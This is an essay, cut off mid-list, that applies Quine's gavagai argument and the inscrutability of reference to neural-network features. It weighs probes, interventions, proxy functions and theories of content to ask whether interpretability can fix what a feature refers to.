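# Can interpretability establish which object a neural network feature refers to?

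## The question: a rabbit, its parts or its appearance

The inscrutability of reference is the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis that no fact settles which objects a speaker's words pick out. Quine led up to it in *Word and Object* (1960) with the story of a linguist who lives, without an interpreter, among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs by and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a tentative translation, then tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in front of rabbits and other things and noting when the speaker agrees. If the speaker agrees whenever a rabbit is in view and disagrees otherwise, the translation seems correct.

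Quine argued that this result fits other translations just as well. "Gavagai" may apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear or a paw still on the animal), or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. In *Gavagai again*, J. R. G. Williams (2008) describes Quine's view that the choice between these makes no significant difference to which sentences count as true or false.

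Pointing does not help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at a stage of it. Asking about number and identity does not settle the question either, because the linguist must also translate the native expression for "is the same as". Suppose he points first at an ear and then at a paw, which are different parts of one rabbit, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker agrees, the linguist can take him to mean either that this rabbit is the same as that rabbit or that this rabbit part belongs to the same animal as that rabbit part. The speaker's answer is correct either way, because the change in how "gavagai" is translated is offset by the change in how "is the same as" is translated. Quine later extended this argument to whole languages, using what he called proxy functions.

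### The same question about a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. Suppose a researcher studies a network that handles both pictures and text, and finds a direction inside it that becomes active when a picture shows a rabbit or a text is about one, but not for dogs or bicycles. She labels it "rabbit". To understand what she is claiming, we need to know what kind of thing she has found.

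A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them and outputs a number, its activation. For a given input x, a layer with d units therefore yields d numbers, which define a point h(x) in a d-dimensional space, the activation space. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), inputs that produce similar activity lie near one another in this space, and the network distinguishes inputs along certain directions in it. A feature is such a direction. The strength of a feature with direction φ for input x is approximately the projection φᵀh(x), which is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products.

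Real layers have thousands of units, but two are enough to show the calculation. If φ = (0.6, 0.8), an input that produces the activations (3, 4) has strength 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and an input that produces (4, −3) has strength 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The second input activates the first unit more than the first input does, so that unit's activation alone is a misleading measure of strength.

Researchers turned to directions because single units often respond to several apparently unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks hold more features than they have units, so the features share units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of interpretability for AI safety, treats this hypothesis as unproven and lists cases in which a single direction does not capture what the network represents. The term "feature" is also used loosely.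 According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it may mean a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behaviour).

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites activations as sums of a few of them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. For example, a researcher collects activations for pictures with and without rabbits, then trains the classifier to find a direction that separates the two sets. In an intervention, the researcher sets, removes or swaps an internal activation and observes what changes downstream. If she increases the activation along the rabbit direction and the network starts to write about rabbits, she has some reason to think the network uses that direction.

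Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Interpretability papers tend to conflate the two. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) both point out that "feature" sometimes means a direction in activation space and sometimes means the curve or the Golden Gate Bridge in the input. If the feature is the vehicle, then "rabbit" names its supposed content. Researchers then have to find out where the vehicle is in the network and what form it takes. They also have to find out what it represents, which they may not know even after locating a direction precisely. For instance, a vision model might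 represent dogs or, in the essay's example, only fluffy-looking things.

### What the label claims

In its weakest sense, the label "rabbit" means that the direction is active when the input contains a rabbit and inactive otherwise. Even this claim can be false. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports numerous features whose automatic labels matched neither the inputs that activated them nor their effects when the experimenters manipulated them. A stronger claim is that the network uses the direction for rabbit-related computation. A still stronger claim is that the direction refers to rabbits.

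Barez and colleagues build the first two claims into their definition of a feature. They define a feature for a concept c as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of c". A concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. It may be a dog or the colour red, or it may have no natural human description. Neither definition mentions reference. Leaving it out makes sense if the goal is a testable definition, but it means that a direction can fully qualify as the rabbit feature while it remains open whether the direction is about rabbits.

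Barez and colleagues come near the gavagai problem. They warn that a direction for some concept may be only one of several structures that encode it, whereas the gavagai problem is that a single structure could have several different contents. Their remark that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect subjective human choices is more relevant. They leave open whether several interpretations can be valid at once.

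### Readings that come apart and readings that never do

The researcher might consider two alternatives to "rabbit" as the content of her direction, "rabbit-appearance" and "undetached rabbit part", which need quite different treatment.

Rabbit-appearance is the look of a rabbit, whatever produces it. A painted wooden decoy has that look, while a rabbit inside a closed sack does not. The two readings predict different results for some inputs, so a researcher can test them by showing the network decoys, or by giving it a story in which the rabbit on the lawn turns out to be wood, and checking whether the direction is active. Some difference between decoy and rabbit must reach the network, through a flaw in the decoy, a caption or the rest of the story. If two photographs match pixel for pixel, the network receives the same input and no test on those photographs alone can succeed. A direction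 that is active for a decoy might represent the appearance, or might represent rabbits and be active in error. The test therefore provides evidence, but theories of content disagree about how to interpret it.

She has no such way to separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because a rabbit is present exactly when some undetached part of one is present. This holds only for undetached parts, since a rabbit's foot on a keyring is a rabbit part with no rabbit present. It also doesn't extend to seeing a particular part, since a screen can hide a rabbit's ears while leaving the rest of the rabbit visible.

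Let R(x) be 1 if the scene that input x shows or describes contains a rabbit, and 0 if it does not. Define P(x) in the same way for undetached rabbit parts and A(x) for rabbit-appearance. Then R(x) = P(x) for every possible x, while R(x) ≠ A(x) for some x. Any score for how well a feature tracks the presence of rabbits, such as accuracy or correlation, is therefore the same for undetached rabbit parts. For example, the probe is trained on pictures that somebody has labeled 1 or 0. The labels are the same for "contains a rabbit" and "contains an undetached rabbit part", so the same training run produces the same probe.

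A direction therefore meets the predictive half of the review's definition for both concepts or for neither. Looking only at presence and absence does not seem to separate the concepts in the causal half either, because an intervention that makes an image generator add a rabbit also makes it add undetached rabbit parts. Examining how a network counts rabbits, or follows one rabbit from frame to frame, might separate them, since one rabbit is not one part. The linguist tried this by asking whether something was the same gavagai, and ran into the problem of translating "same". It is much less clear whether that problem is as serious for someone who can look inside the speaker.

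Underdetermination means that the evidence so far does not decide between two readings, but further evidence could. Inscrutability, in Quine's sense, is the claim that nothing could decide, because there is no fact to find. A researcher who has never shown her network a decoy faces underdetermination. Because rabbits and their undetached parts always occur together, one large and popular class of tests cannot distinguish them, but this does not by itself establish inscrutability.

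Quine's candidates were rabbits, rabbit stages, undetached rabbit parts, the single scattered object that consists of all rabbits, and rabbithood. Each is present whenever a rabbit is. He did not include appearances, though he did discuss counterfeit rabbits, to argue that the linguist should match stimulations across the two languages rather than animals. The pattern of light on the eye prompts the speaker to agree, and a good enough fake produces the same pattern. The appearance reading belongs to the newer debate about minds and machines. It may well matter more in practice than Quine's alternatives, since an auditor would want to know whether a system's goal concerns people's welfare or the appearance of it.

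### Who has raised the problem for networks

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, which he translated from French into English in 2026, applies Quine directly to neural networks. He finds the linguist's predicament both in the engineer who wants to know what a network designates and in the network during training, when it receives labelled pictures and has to learn what each label applies to. His example is an image classifier that was trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and that learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow.

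He also argues, following Wittgenstein, that people learn to apply words through examples and use, and that no rule fixes the application, because any rule would need a further rule for applying it. Engineers let networks learn from examples because they could not write the rules down, so he thinks it is pointless to look for the rules afterwards. He considers complete explanation a vain hope but thinks partial interpretation is still worth having, above all where opaque systems discriminate against people. In his view, a "residual inscrutability of reference" still remains whenever anyone speaks of any object, whether through a network or through their own mind.

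The wolf example does not support so strong a conclusion, because wolves and snow can be separated. A few photographs of wolves on dry grass and of empty ski slopes would show which of the two the classifier responds to. Demichelis takes the example from a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, which introduced LIME, a tool for finding which pixels a decision depended on. Demichelis himself says that the classifier may persist in its mistake "without other elements to indicate otherwise", which describes underdetermination. In his retelling of the gavagai story, the rivals are the rabbit's ears, its whiskers, its head or the animal in a certain position, and an experimenter could cover or vary most of those. An argument that reference in networks is inscrutable would need rivals like the undetached part, which his examples do not include.

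Williams and colleagues are more guarded. They ask what makes a representation represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and leave the answer to theories of content. It might depend on a vector's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states. "Cat-shaped things" is another appearance reading, so the rivals they name are separable. They also cite the philosopher Harding's 2023 work on iterative null space projection, a method that repeatedly finds and deletes the directions that predict some property. Harding argued that it fails to distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one, but this is a limit of one method and another might do better.

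Quine also comes up in more mathematical work. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that two models can make the same testable predictions with radically different internals, so one model's concepts may have no counterpart in the other. They prove that a translation must exist under certain conditions, and that the result still holds when those conditions are only approximately met. This would be real progress on matching a network's internal variables with a person's. It would not obviously settle what either variable refers to, since a variable that translates perfectly into the human concept "rabbit" would still have whatever indeterminacy Quine found in the word.

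Few studies seem to test the question directly. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) is a related paper on consciousness. Lässig trained networks to classify handwritten digits and measured how ambiguous their content is given only their pattern of connections. He reports that the connections can fix the content unambiguously, and that he could recover an input unit's position in the image from them with an R² of up to 0.844, where 1 would be perfect. However, these contents are digits and positions, and a digit differs far more plainly from another digit than from its own undetached strokes.

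## The theoretical argument that no evidence fixes reference

Quine gave two arguments for the inscrutability of reference. In *Word and Object* (1960), he reinterprets "gavagai" along with a few related words, such as the native expressions for "same" and "two". In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), he reinterprets every name and predicate in a language at once. Critics have seriously weakened the first argument, but they have been much less successful against the second.

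Both arguments concern single terms. Nobody disputes how to translate "Gavagai" as a one-word sentence, since the speaker agrees to it whenever a rabbit is present. The dispute is over what the term "gavagai" applies to when it occurs inside longer sentences.

### Adjusting the words around "gavagai"

A linguist who prefers the parts reading can adjust the native number words just as he adjusted "same". Calvo Garzon's Glasgow doctoral thesis, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (1999), gives an example in which the natives use Spanish number words. Suppose a native sees two rabbits and says "dos gavagai". The linguist can translate "dos" as "there are two" and "gavagai" as "rabbits". He can also translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit parts" if he translates "dos" as "there are two animals which are composed of". The second translation is odd, but it is true in the same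 situations as the first.

This translation of "dos" fails when the speaker counts something other than animals. The philosopher Christopher Hookway noticed that "dos rosas" would now mean that there are two animals composed of undetached rose parts, which is false of any pair of roses. He suggests, on Quine's behalf, letting the translation of "dos" depend on the noun that follows it. A linguist who reinterprets every noun this way needs one clause for animals, another for plants, another for minerals and so on. The earlier argument therefore depends partly on adjustments that Quine has not spelled out. He shows how to adjust a couple of words, and his opponents keep finding sentences that require a further adjustment.

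### Proxy functions

The later argument replaces these piecemeal repairs with a general method. A proxy function f assigns each object x a substitute f(x), with no two objects sharing a substitute. Quine's definition in *Pursuit of Truth*, quoted in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (Reynolds, 1994), also requires that we can specify f(x) whenever we can specify x. We then use f to reinterpret every word. A name that referred to x now refers to f(x), a predicate that was true of x is now true of f(x), and a relation that held between x and y now holds between f(x) and f(y).

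*Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout on metaphysics, reinterprets words by mapping each object to the rest of the world. "Harry" then refers to the world minus Harry, and "is tall" applies to anything that consists of the world minus one tall thing. "Harry is tall" is still true under this reinterpretation.

The same function, f(x) = the universe minus x, works for rabbits. Suppose there are exactly three rabbits, a white one called Alba and two brown ones called Bramble and Clover. The objects can't include the universe itself, since taking it away from itself leaves nothing. "Alba" now refers to the universe minus Alba. "Rabbit" applies only to the universe minus Alba, the universe minus Bramble and the universe minus Clover. "White" applies to the universe minus Alba and to the universe minus any other white thing, such as a sheet of paper.

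| Sentence | Reinterpreted meaning | Truth value on both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Alba is white. | The universe minus Alba is the universe minus a white thing. | True |
| Bramble is white. | The universe minus Bramble is the universe minus a white thing. | False |
| Every rabbit is white. | Everything that is the universe minus a rabbit is also the universe minus a white thing. | False |
| Exactly one rabbit is white. | Exactly one thing that is the universe minus a rabbit is also the universe minus a white thing. | True |
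| Alba is the same rabbit as Clover. | The universe minus Alba is the same thing as the universe minus Clover. | False |

The same holds for every other sentence. Take a name n for an object a, and a predicate P. On the new reading, "n is P" is true if f(a) is the substitute of something that was P. Since f never gives two objects the same substitute, this happens exactly when a itself was P. The truth of a sentence with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of the sentences inside it, so it doesn't change either. "Every" and "some" now range over the substitutes. Each original object has one substitute, so "every rabbit is white" still has two counterexamples.

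The function f also preserves identity, because f(x) = f(y) exactly when x = y, so three rabbits have three substitutes. Words such as "same" and "two" can therefore keep their ordinary meanings, and the linguist no longer needs separate clauses for roses and stones.

We have reinterpreted the predicates "furry" and "weighs two kilograms" as well, so it is no objection that the universe minus Alba is not furry and does not weigh two kilograms. Considering new situations does not help either, because we can define f(x) in each possible situation as that situation's universe minus x. Hilary Putnam, who developed Quine's argument into an attack on realism, used proxy functions that guarantee the same truth values in every possible world. The compensated reading therefore agrees with the ordinary one on the truth conditions of every sentence.

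### Do the two readings really fit the same evidence?

Reynolds argues that the original and reinterpreted sentences do not fit the same evidence, at least by Quine's own account of evidence. His example uses a function f that maps London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, the moon to London and everything else to itself. "London is foggy" becomes "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy", where the f-inverse of a thing is whatever f maps to it. The new sentence means that Everest is the substitute for something foggy. Suppose someone receives good but misleading evidence that Everest never existed. She will still agree that London is foggy but will no longer accept the sentence about f(London), since she thinks "f(London)" refers to nothing. Quine wanted speakers to agree or disagree with a translation in the same circumstances as with the original, and here they don't. Putnam's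 guarantee that the two sentences have the same truth value in every possible world doesn't remove the difference, because a person who gives up her belief in Everest also gives up her belief that the sentences are equivalent.

The function that maps each thing to the rest of the universe is less vulnerable to this objection. Anyone who believes in Alba and in other things already accepts the parts that make up the rest of Alba's universe, though they could still deny that these scattered parts together count as an object.

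Reynolds also objects that the translation supports different inferences from the original. From "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy" we can infer that something is f(London), but we can't infer this from "London is foggy". He concedes that this mismatch would occur even if f mapped everything to itself, so that the words kept their original referents. The mismatch therefore seems to come from the wording of the translation, not the choice of referents. Reynolds thinks it still blocks Quine's argument, because Quine treated all evidence for reference as evidence for translation. This is a fair objection to how Quine reached his conclusion, but it doesn't change the mathematical fact that the two assignments of referents agree on the truth of every sentence, which is what matters for finding out what a network's feature refers to.

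### Evans and the brown rabbit with a white foot

Gareth Evans made the best-known attack on the parts reading in "Identity and Predication" (1975). Quine had assumed that only words like "same" and "two" could show whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to their parts. Evans pointed to simpler evidence, the way speakers combine "gavagai" with words like "white".

Evans accepted Quine's restriction of the evidence to what speakers agree and disagree with. A speaker agrees to "white here and rabbit here" whenever there is a rabbit nearby and also something white. The speaker agrees to "white rabbit" only when the white is spread in a certain way within the boundaries of one animal. A large white area made up of rabbit isn't enough. If several brown rabbits with white tails huddle so that their tails form one continuous white patch, there is plenty of white rabbit fur in view but no white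 rabbit. According to Evans, we say that a term applies to rabbits in order to explain facts like this, and the meanings of "same" and "two" come later.

A brown rabbit with a white foot is a problem for the parts reading. The foot is white, and it is an undetached rabbit part. If "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts and "blanco" means "white", the speaker should agree to "blanco gavagai?" in front of this animal, but he doesn't.

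A Quinean can answer by reinterpreting "blanco" too. If it means "part of a white rabbit", it no longer applies to the brown rabbit's parts, but speakers also call paper and snow "blanco". If it means "part of a white thing", it covers paper and snow, but the problem returns because a claw on the brown rabbit's white foot is part of a white thing, the foot. Hookway therefore proposed that "blanco" means "part of a white animal" next to "gavagai" and "white" elsewhere. Calvo Garzon replaces "animal" with "rabbit", since otherwise a white cat would make "blanco gavagai" true.

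Evans's second case is a rabbit that is partly red and partly green. If the Quinean reads "partly red" as "red" and applies it to a part, then such a rabbit would need a part that is both red and green all over. Calvo Garzon avoids this by applying "partly red" to the whole rabbit that the part belongs to, which works but means that the rule for "partly" alone now has four clauses.

This growing complexity is a weakness if a theory of meaning is supposed to describe something in the speaker, as Evans thought it was. In a later paper (1981) he imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore a hundred simple sentences. One theory has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another has twenty-one, one for each word and one for combining a name with a predicate. The two theories give every sentence the same truth conditions, but they suggest different mechanisms in the speaker.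 If a stroke left her unable to understand "Fa" but able to understand the other ninety-nine sentences, that would favour the first theory, whereas losing every sentence that contains "F", or every sentence that contains "a", would favour the second.

Hookway's reading of "blanco" has a similar problem. It suggests that one state is responsible for understanding the word next to "gavagai" and a different state for understanding it everywhere else. If neuroscientists found that a single state was responsible in both cases, this would count against the reading. In a neural network, a researcher could look for such a state directly or delete a direction deliberately, rather than relying on accidental damage such as a stroke.

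Calvo Garzon responds with a parts reading that needs no special clauses. On this reading, "gavagai" applies to any undetached part that makes up 99 per cent of a rabbit, including 99 per cent of its surface, and "blanco" means "white". A brown rabbit with a white foot has no white part of that size, so the speaker rightly disagrees. Each rabbit has indefinitely many such parts, so "dos" has to mean "two that do not overlap" or the count would be wrong. Any two 99 per cent parts of one rabbit share at least 98 per cent of it, while parts of different rabbits share nothing. This meaning of "dos" therefore gives the right count for rabbits, and also for roses and stones.

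The proxy function reading needs even less ingenuity, because "white" follows one rule in all contexts and applies to the universe minus any white thing. The universe minus the white foot satisfies "white" but not "rabbit", because a foot is not a rabbit. The universe minus the brown rabbit satisfies "rabbit" but not "white". Neither satisfies both, so "white rabbit" is false of this animal, as it should be. Each word also has exactly one rule, as in the ordinary theory, so Evans's stroke patient would provide no evidence against this reading. His argument defeats the simplest parts reading and makes some of its successors look implausible, but it does not count against readings that copy the structure of the ordinary one.

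### Whether the simpler account should win

Most people's reaction to these readings is that nobody would mean such a thing. McGinn defends this reaction in *Determinacy of Translation*, arguing that Quine "inflates mere logical possibility into serious science". Physicists can dismiss the idea that newly observed electrons might be positively charged because they assume uniformity. McGinn thinks we can dismiss the idea that other people mean undetached rabbit parts for the same reason.

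A Quinean would reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. An electron has a charge whether or not anyone measures it, so it makes sense to ask which guess about the charge is more probable. Quine claimed that there is no corresponding fact about reference. He agreed that we should use the ordinary translation, but only because it is more convenient.

Crispin Wright (1997) turned Quine's denial of hidden facts about meaning against him. Simplicity doesn't usually guarantee truth, because the world may be more complicated than our simplest theory of it. But if there are no hidden facts about meaning, a simple theory of meaning can't miss any hidden complexity, and the best theory by ordinary scientific standards is true just because it is the best. This argument would rule out a reading that needs Hookway's many clauses, but it has less force against a reading with as few clauses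 as the ordinary one.

Wright's other argument is about the concepts a theory attributes to the speaker. He argues that having the concept of an undetached rabbit part requires the concept of the rabbit it is part of, and that having the concept of a rabbit stage requires the concept of the animal whose stage it is. A theory that uses these odd concepts in its basic rules therefore credits the speaker with all the concepts the ordinary theory does, plus extra ones. If nothing in the speaker's behaviour calls for the extra concepts, we should leave them out. This objection applies to both the 99 per cent reading and the universe minus a rabbit.

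Calvo Garzon's answer depends on how a mind stores its concepts. According to the language-of-thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor defended, thinking consists of operations on sentence-like strings of inner symbols. The same symbol can occur in many strings, just as a word can occur in many sentences. Wright's ranking follows from this hypothesis because the string for "99 per cent undetached rabbit part" contains the symbol for "rabbit", so anyone who uses the complex concept also uses the simple one.

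The alternative is a recurrent neural network like those Jeff Elman built in the early 1990s. Activation in such a network can flow back to earlier units as well as forward, which lets the network process a sentence word by word. Elman trained one to predict words in sentences and found that its hidden units (those between input and output) had developed a pattern of activity for each word, with similar patterns for similar words. A network like this contains no written-out string with a rabbit symbol as one of its parts. Calvo Garzon concludes that if the mind works this way, psychological simplicity favours neither the ordinary theory of reference nor the odd one.

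This conclusion depends on the claim about architecture, which work on interpretability could weaken. Researchers might find directions that a network reuses in many contexts, and these would behave somewhat like Fodor's symbols. If a network had one direction for rabbits and represented rabbit parts by combining that direction with another for parts, Wright's ranking might apply to the network after all.

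Even so, the argument would face a difficulty on any architecture, because calling the simpler direction "rabbit" and the combination "rabbit part" already assumes a reading. The researcher can see only that one vehicle is simpler than another, and a simple vehicle may refer to something that we can describe only in a complicated way. The proxy reading requires only that a scheme on which the speaker's word refers to the universe minus a rabbit gets all the truth conditions right, not that she thinks about universes and subtraction.

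### Lewis, Putnam and the attempt to add a constraint

David Lewis looked for the missing constraint in the world rather than in the speaker. In papers from 1983 and 1984, he argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. Negative charge is natural, while being either an electron or a teapot is not. A property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Lewis held that natural properties are better candidates for reference, and that the correct interpretation of a speaker is the one that best combines fit with her use of words and the naturalness of what it assigns to them.

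This gives a reason to reject the proxies. Two rabbits resemble each other more than either resembles a hat. The universe minus one rabbit resembles the universe minus another almost perfectly, but it resembles the universe minus a hat about equally well, so the substitutes for rabbits have no special similarity to each other. We also need to define "rabbit" before we can define "the universe minus a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", which counts against both as candidates. The comparison with rabbit stages is less clear, because Lewis himself thought that a lasting object is a sum of its stages, so a full definition of "rabbit" might well have to mention them.

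Putnam replied to such proposals that they only add another sentence to our theory, such as "words refer to natural properties" or "words refer to what causes us to use them". The proxy function can reinterpret this sentence like any other. "Cause" will then apply to the substitutes of causally related things, and "natural" to the substitutes of natural properties. The new sentence is still true under this reinterpretation, so it doesn't seem to rule out any interpretation.

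Lewis replied that this misunderstands his proposal, which requires an interpretation to actually assign natural properties to words, not just to make the sentence "words refer to natural properties" true. Similarly, a child cannot get into an adults-only club by reinterpreting "adult" on the notice. Reynolds objects that Putnam's strategy does not help Quine, who needs to persuade people who accept the ordinary view of reference. They have no reason to accept a reinterpretation of their own objections. At most, the reinterpretation protects someone who already believes that reference is inscrutable.

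These replies seem right as far as they go, but Putnam can still reasonably ask why reference should depend on naturalness or causation. For any relation that links "rabbit" to rabbits, another links it to their substitutes, and anyone who thinks only one of these relations is reference should be able to explain what makes that one special.

### McGee and one's own language

Vann McGee, in "Inscrutability and Its Discontents" (2005), accepts much of Quine's argument but denies that speakers should doubt what their own words refer to. When an English speaker says that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, the statement is true because of what "refers" means, and it needs no support from causes or natural properties. McGee extends reference to other languages by translation, so "gavagai" refers to rabbits if "rabbit" is the right translation of it.

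According to Nimtz (2005), the case for indeterminacy assumes that facts about reference depend on other facts, and that reference is a substantial relation between words and things. If there is nothing more to know about reference than trivialities like "'rabbit' refers to rabbits", it's hard to see how anything could be indeterminate. Nimtz thinks such views avoid the problem without solving it.

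For a network, McGee's view mostly turns the problem of reference into one of translation. A feature is not a word of the researcher's language, so she cannot find its referent just by removing quotation marks. She has to decide whether to translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", which apply to different things in her own language. The evidence for one translation over the other is the same evidence that Quine, Evans and Wright were arguing about. McGee's view does, however, let her take the meaning of her label for granted and ask only whether it fits the feature.

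### Whether it helps to see inside

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares several projects of interpretation by the facts they let the interpreter use. Quine and Donald Davidson allowed only behaviour, which Quine's linguist studies by watching and questioning people. Lewis (1974) allowed every physical fact about a person, whom he called Karl, and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers proposes a computational version for AI systems, in which the interpreter starts from the system's algorithm, its computational states and the relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

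Chalmers points out that Lewis's problem was imaginary, since nobody has a complete physical description of a person, whereas researchers can know nearly all the algorithmic facts about a network. They can also find out what it would do under other conditions. This should affect some of the disputes above. A researcher could check whether a network handles "white" the same way next to "rabbit" and next to "paper", which is the kind of evidence Evans wanted. She could also look for the reusable parts that Wright's argument about concepts seems to depend on.

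The list includes facts about the environment because of another of Putnam's arguments. He imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is not H₂O but another substance, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. A person there who is internally just like us uses the word "water" for XYZ. If Putnam is right, two networks could perform identical computations and still refer to different things.

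The larger inventory does not rule out reinterpretation by a proxy function. Each fact in it connects a state of the system with a state of the world or with another state of the system. For example, the speaker agreed in a certain scene, or the direction had strength 5 for a certain picture. On the ordinary reading, the direction is active when a rabbit is in front of the camera. On the compensated reading, it is active when the universe minus a rabbit stands in the reinterpreted relation "in front of" to the universe minus the camera. These conditions hold in exactly the same scenes, so any observation that fits one fits the other, and collecting more observations does not help. Facts about weights and activations do not distinguish between the readings either, because the proxy function changes only the content we assign to a vehicle, not the vehicle itself.

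The same goes for comparisons between networks. Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell developed a measure of how similarly two networks organise their concepts, which compares the distances between all the representations in one network with those in the other. The philosopher Paul Churchland took this as the basis for a robust theory of translation between networks. Calvo Garzon argues that it still allows more than one translation. In any case, matching distances would not exclude proxies, since a proxy function leaves the distances unchanged.

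Calvo Garzon goes further, holding that even complete knowledge of the brain would leave the choice of referent open. He cites Quine's remark that we cannot expect "a distinctive mechanism for every purported distinction" that people can express in talk about minds. Quine may be right, but his remark does not rule out a mechanism, or a relation to the environment, that distinguishes rabbits from the rest of the universe.

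A fact about reference itself would be of a different kind. Suppose that reference is some causal relation between things in the world and a feature. We can then ask whether the feature stands in that relation to Alba or to the universe minus Alba. A proxy function preserves the truth values of sentences, but it does not preserve physical relations. Light travels from Alba to the camera. The universe minus Alba includes the camera itself, but nearly all of the rest, such as the far side of the moon, makes no difference to the picture. If reference is this causal relation, the physical and computational facts can settle which object the feature refers to.

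The list of facts does not show which relation is the right one. Chalmers therefore makes his project depend on a theory of how internal states get their content. We could use that theory, together with the computational and environmental facts, to work out what the system believes and wants. He says we are not close to a complete theory of this kind, though he expects partial ones to be possible. Causal theories and teleological theories, which appeal to what a state is for, are attempts at such a theory. With a causal theory, it should be fairly easy to distinguish Alba from the rest of the universe, but it may be much harder to distinguish her from her undetached parts, because the camera receives light only from the side of her that faces it.

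## Theories of what gives an internal state its content

A theory of content specifies the relation that makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Philosophers developed such theories for human and animal minds. They look for a natural relation, such as causation or selection, because explaining meaning by appeal to states that already mean something would be circular. The main candidates are correlation, use, selected function and similarity of structure. They lead to different answers about whether the researcher's direction is about rabbits or rabbit-appearance, but none clearly separates rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

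### Correlation and the problem of error

According to informational theories, a state in a brain or a network represents whatever it correlates with, in the way that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the strict version that Fred Dretske proposed in 1981, in which a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given the state, is 1, provided that certain background conditions hold. Other theorists require only that the state make p more probable.

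Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a graded measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Imagine 100 pictures, of which 48 show a rabbit, 2 show a wooden decoy and 50 show neither. The researcher's direction is active for the rabbits and the decoys, which make up half of the pictures, so our uncertainty about whether it is active is 1 bit. Learning whether a picture shows a rabbit-appearance removes all of that uncertainty, so the direction carries 1 bit of information about rabbit-appearance. If we learn only whether the picture shows a rabbit, some uncertainty remains, because 2 of the 52 pictures without a rabbit also activate the direction. It therefore carries about 0.88 bits about rabbits, and the same amount about undetached rabbit parts,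 since the same 48 pictures show them.

If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, this direction represents rabbit-appearance and is correct about the decoys. The same reasoning can reclassify any error as correct. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the example of a state that dogs normally activate and that a horse activates in poor light. The state correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog", so on this theory it represents the former and is never wrong, although we would like to say that it represents dogs and is wrong about the horse. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

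Dretske's solution was that only the correlations at the end of a learning period fix a state's content. If the learner saw only real rabbits during that period, a later activation by a decoy is a mistake. Fodor objected that a decoy would also have activated the state during the learning period if the learner had seen one, so the state never indicated rabbits as opposed to rabbits or decoys.

Fodor proposed that a state's mistaken activations depend on its correct ones. On this view, the state refers to rabbits if decoys activate it only because rabbits do, while rabbits would still activate it if decoys did not. But for a classifier that responds to shape, the dependence seems to be reversed, since rabbits activate the state only because they have the right shape. The proposal also doesn't settle whether the state refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, because nothing could break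 its link to the parts while leaving its link to rabbits intact.

### What the system does with the state

Correlation is also too common to be all there is to representation. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink that was available where it was printed. He navigates by the map and does nothing that depends on the ink, so for him the map represents the streets. Use theories generalise this and hold that a state's content depends on what the system does with it. A state that cannot influence the rest of the system has no use there, however much information it carries. *Use and usability* (2026) makes this point about brains, where one area cannot use a state in another area if that state cannot influence it.

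A probe can detect information that a model carries but does not use. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a probe could in principle have recovered the list of moves and worked out the board itself, even if the model made no use of the board. The experimenters therefore changed the activations and found that the model's predicted moves changed as expected.

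A use theorist would look at what the network infers from the rabbit direction. If the network predicts that the thing on the lawn will eat clover and run from a dog, that is a reason to prefer "rabbit" to "rabbit-appearance", because these predictions fit rabbits but not decoys. Counting does not rule out undetached rabbit parts in the same way, because if the content of the network's counting states also depends only on use, we can reinterpret those states just as Quine's linguist reinterpreted "two".

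Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise a more general version of this objection in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Indefinitely many systems of representations are internally coherent, so coherence alone doesn't explain why a system fits our world and not some other. The explanation also has to include something that involves the world.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding combined correlation and use in 2023, and added a requirement about error. Her criteria, as Yetman quotes them, state when a pattern of activations represents a property Z of the inputs to some task:

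- Information: the pattern bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
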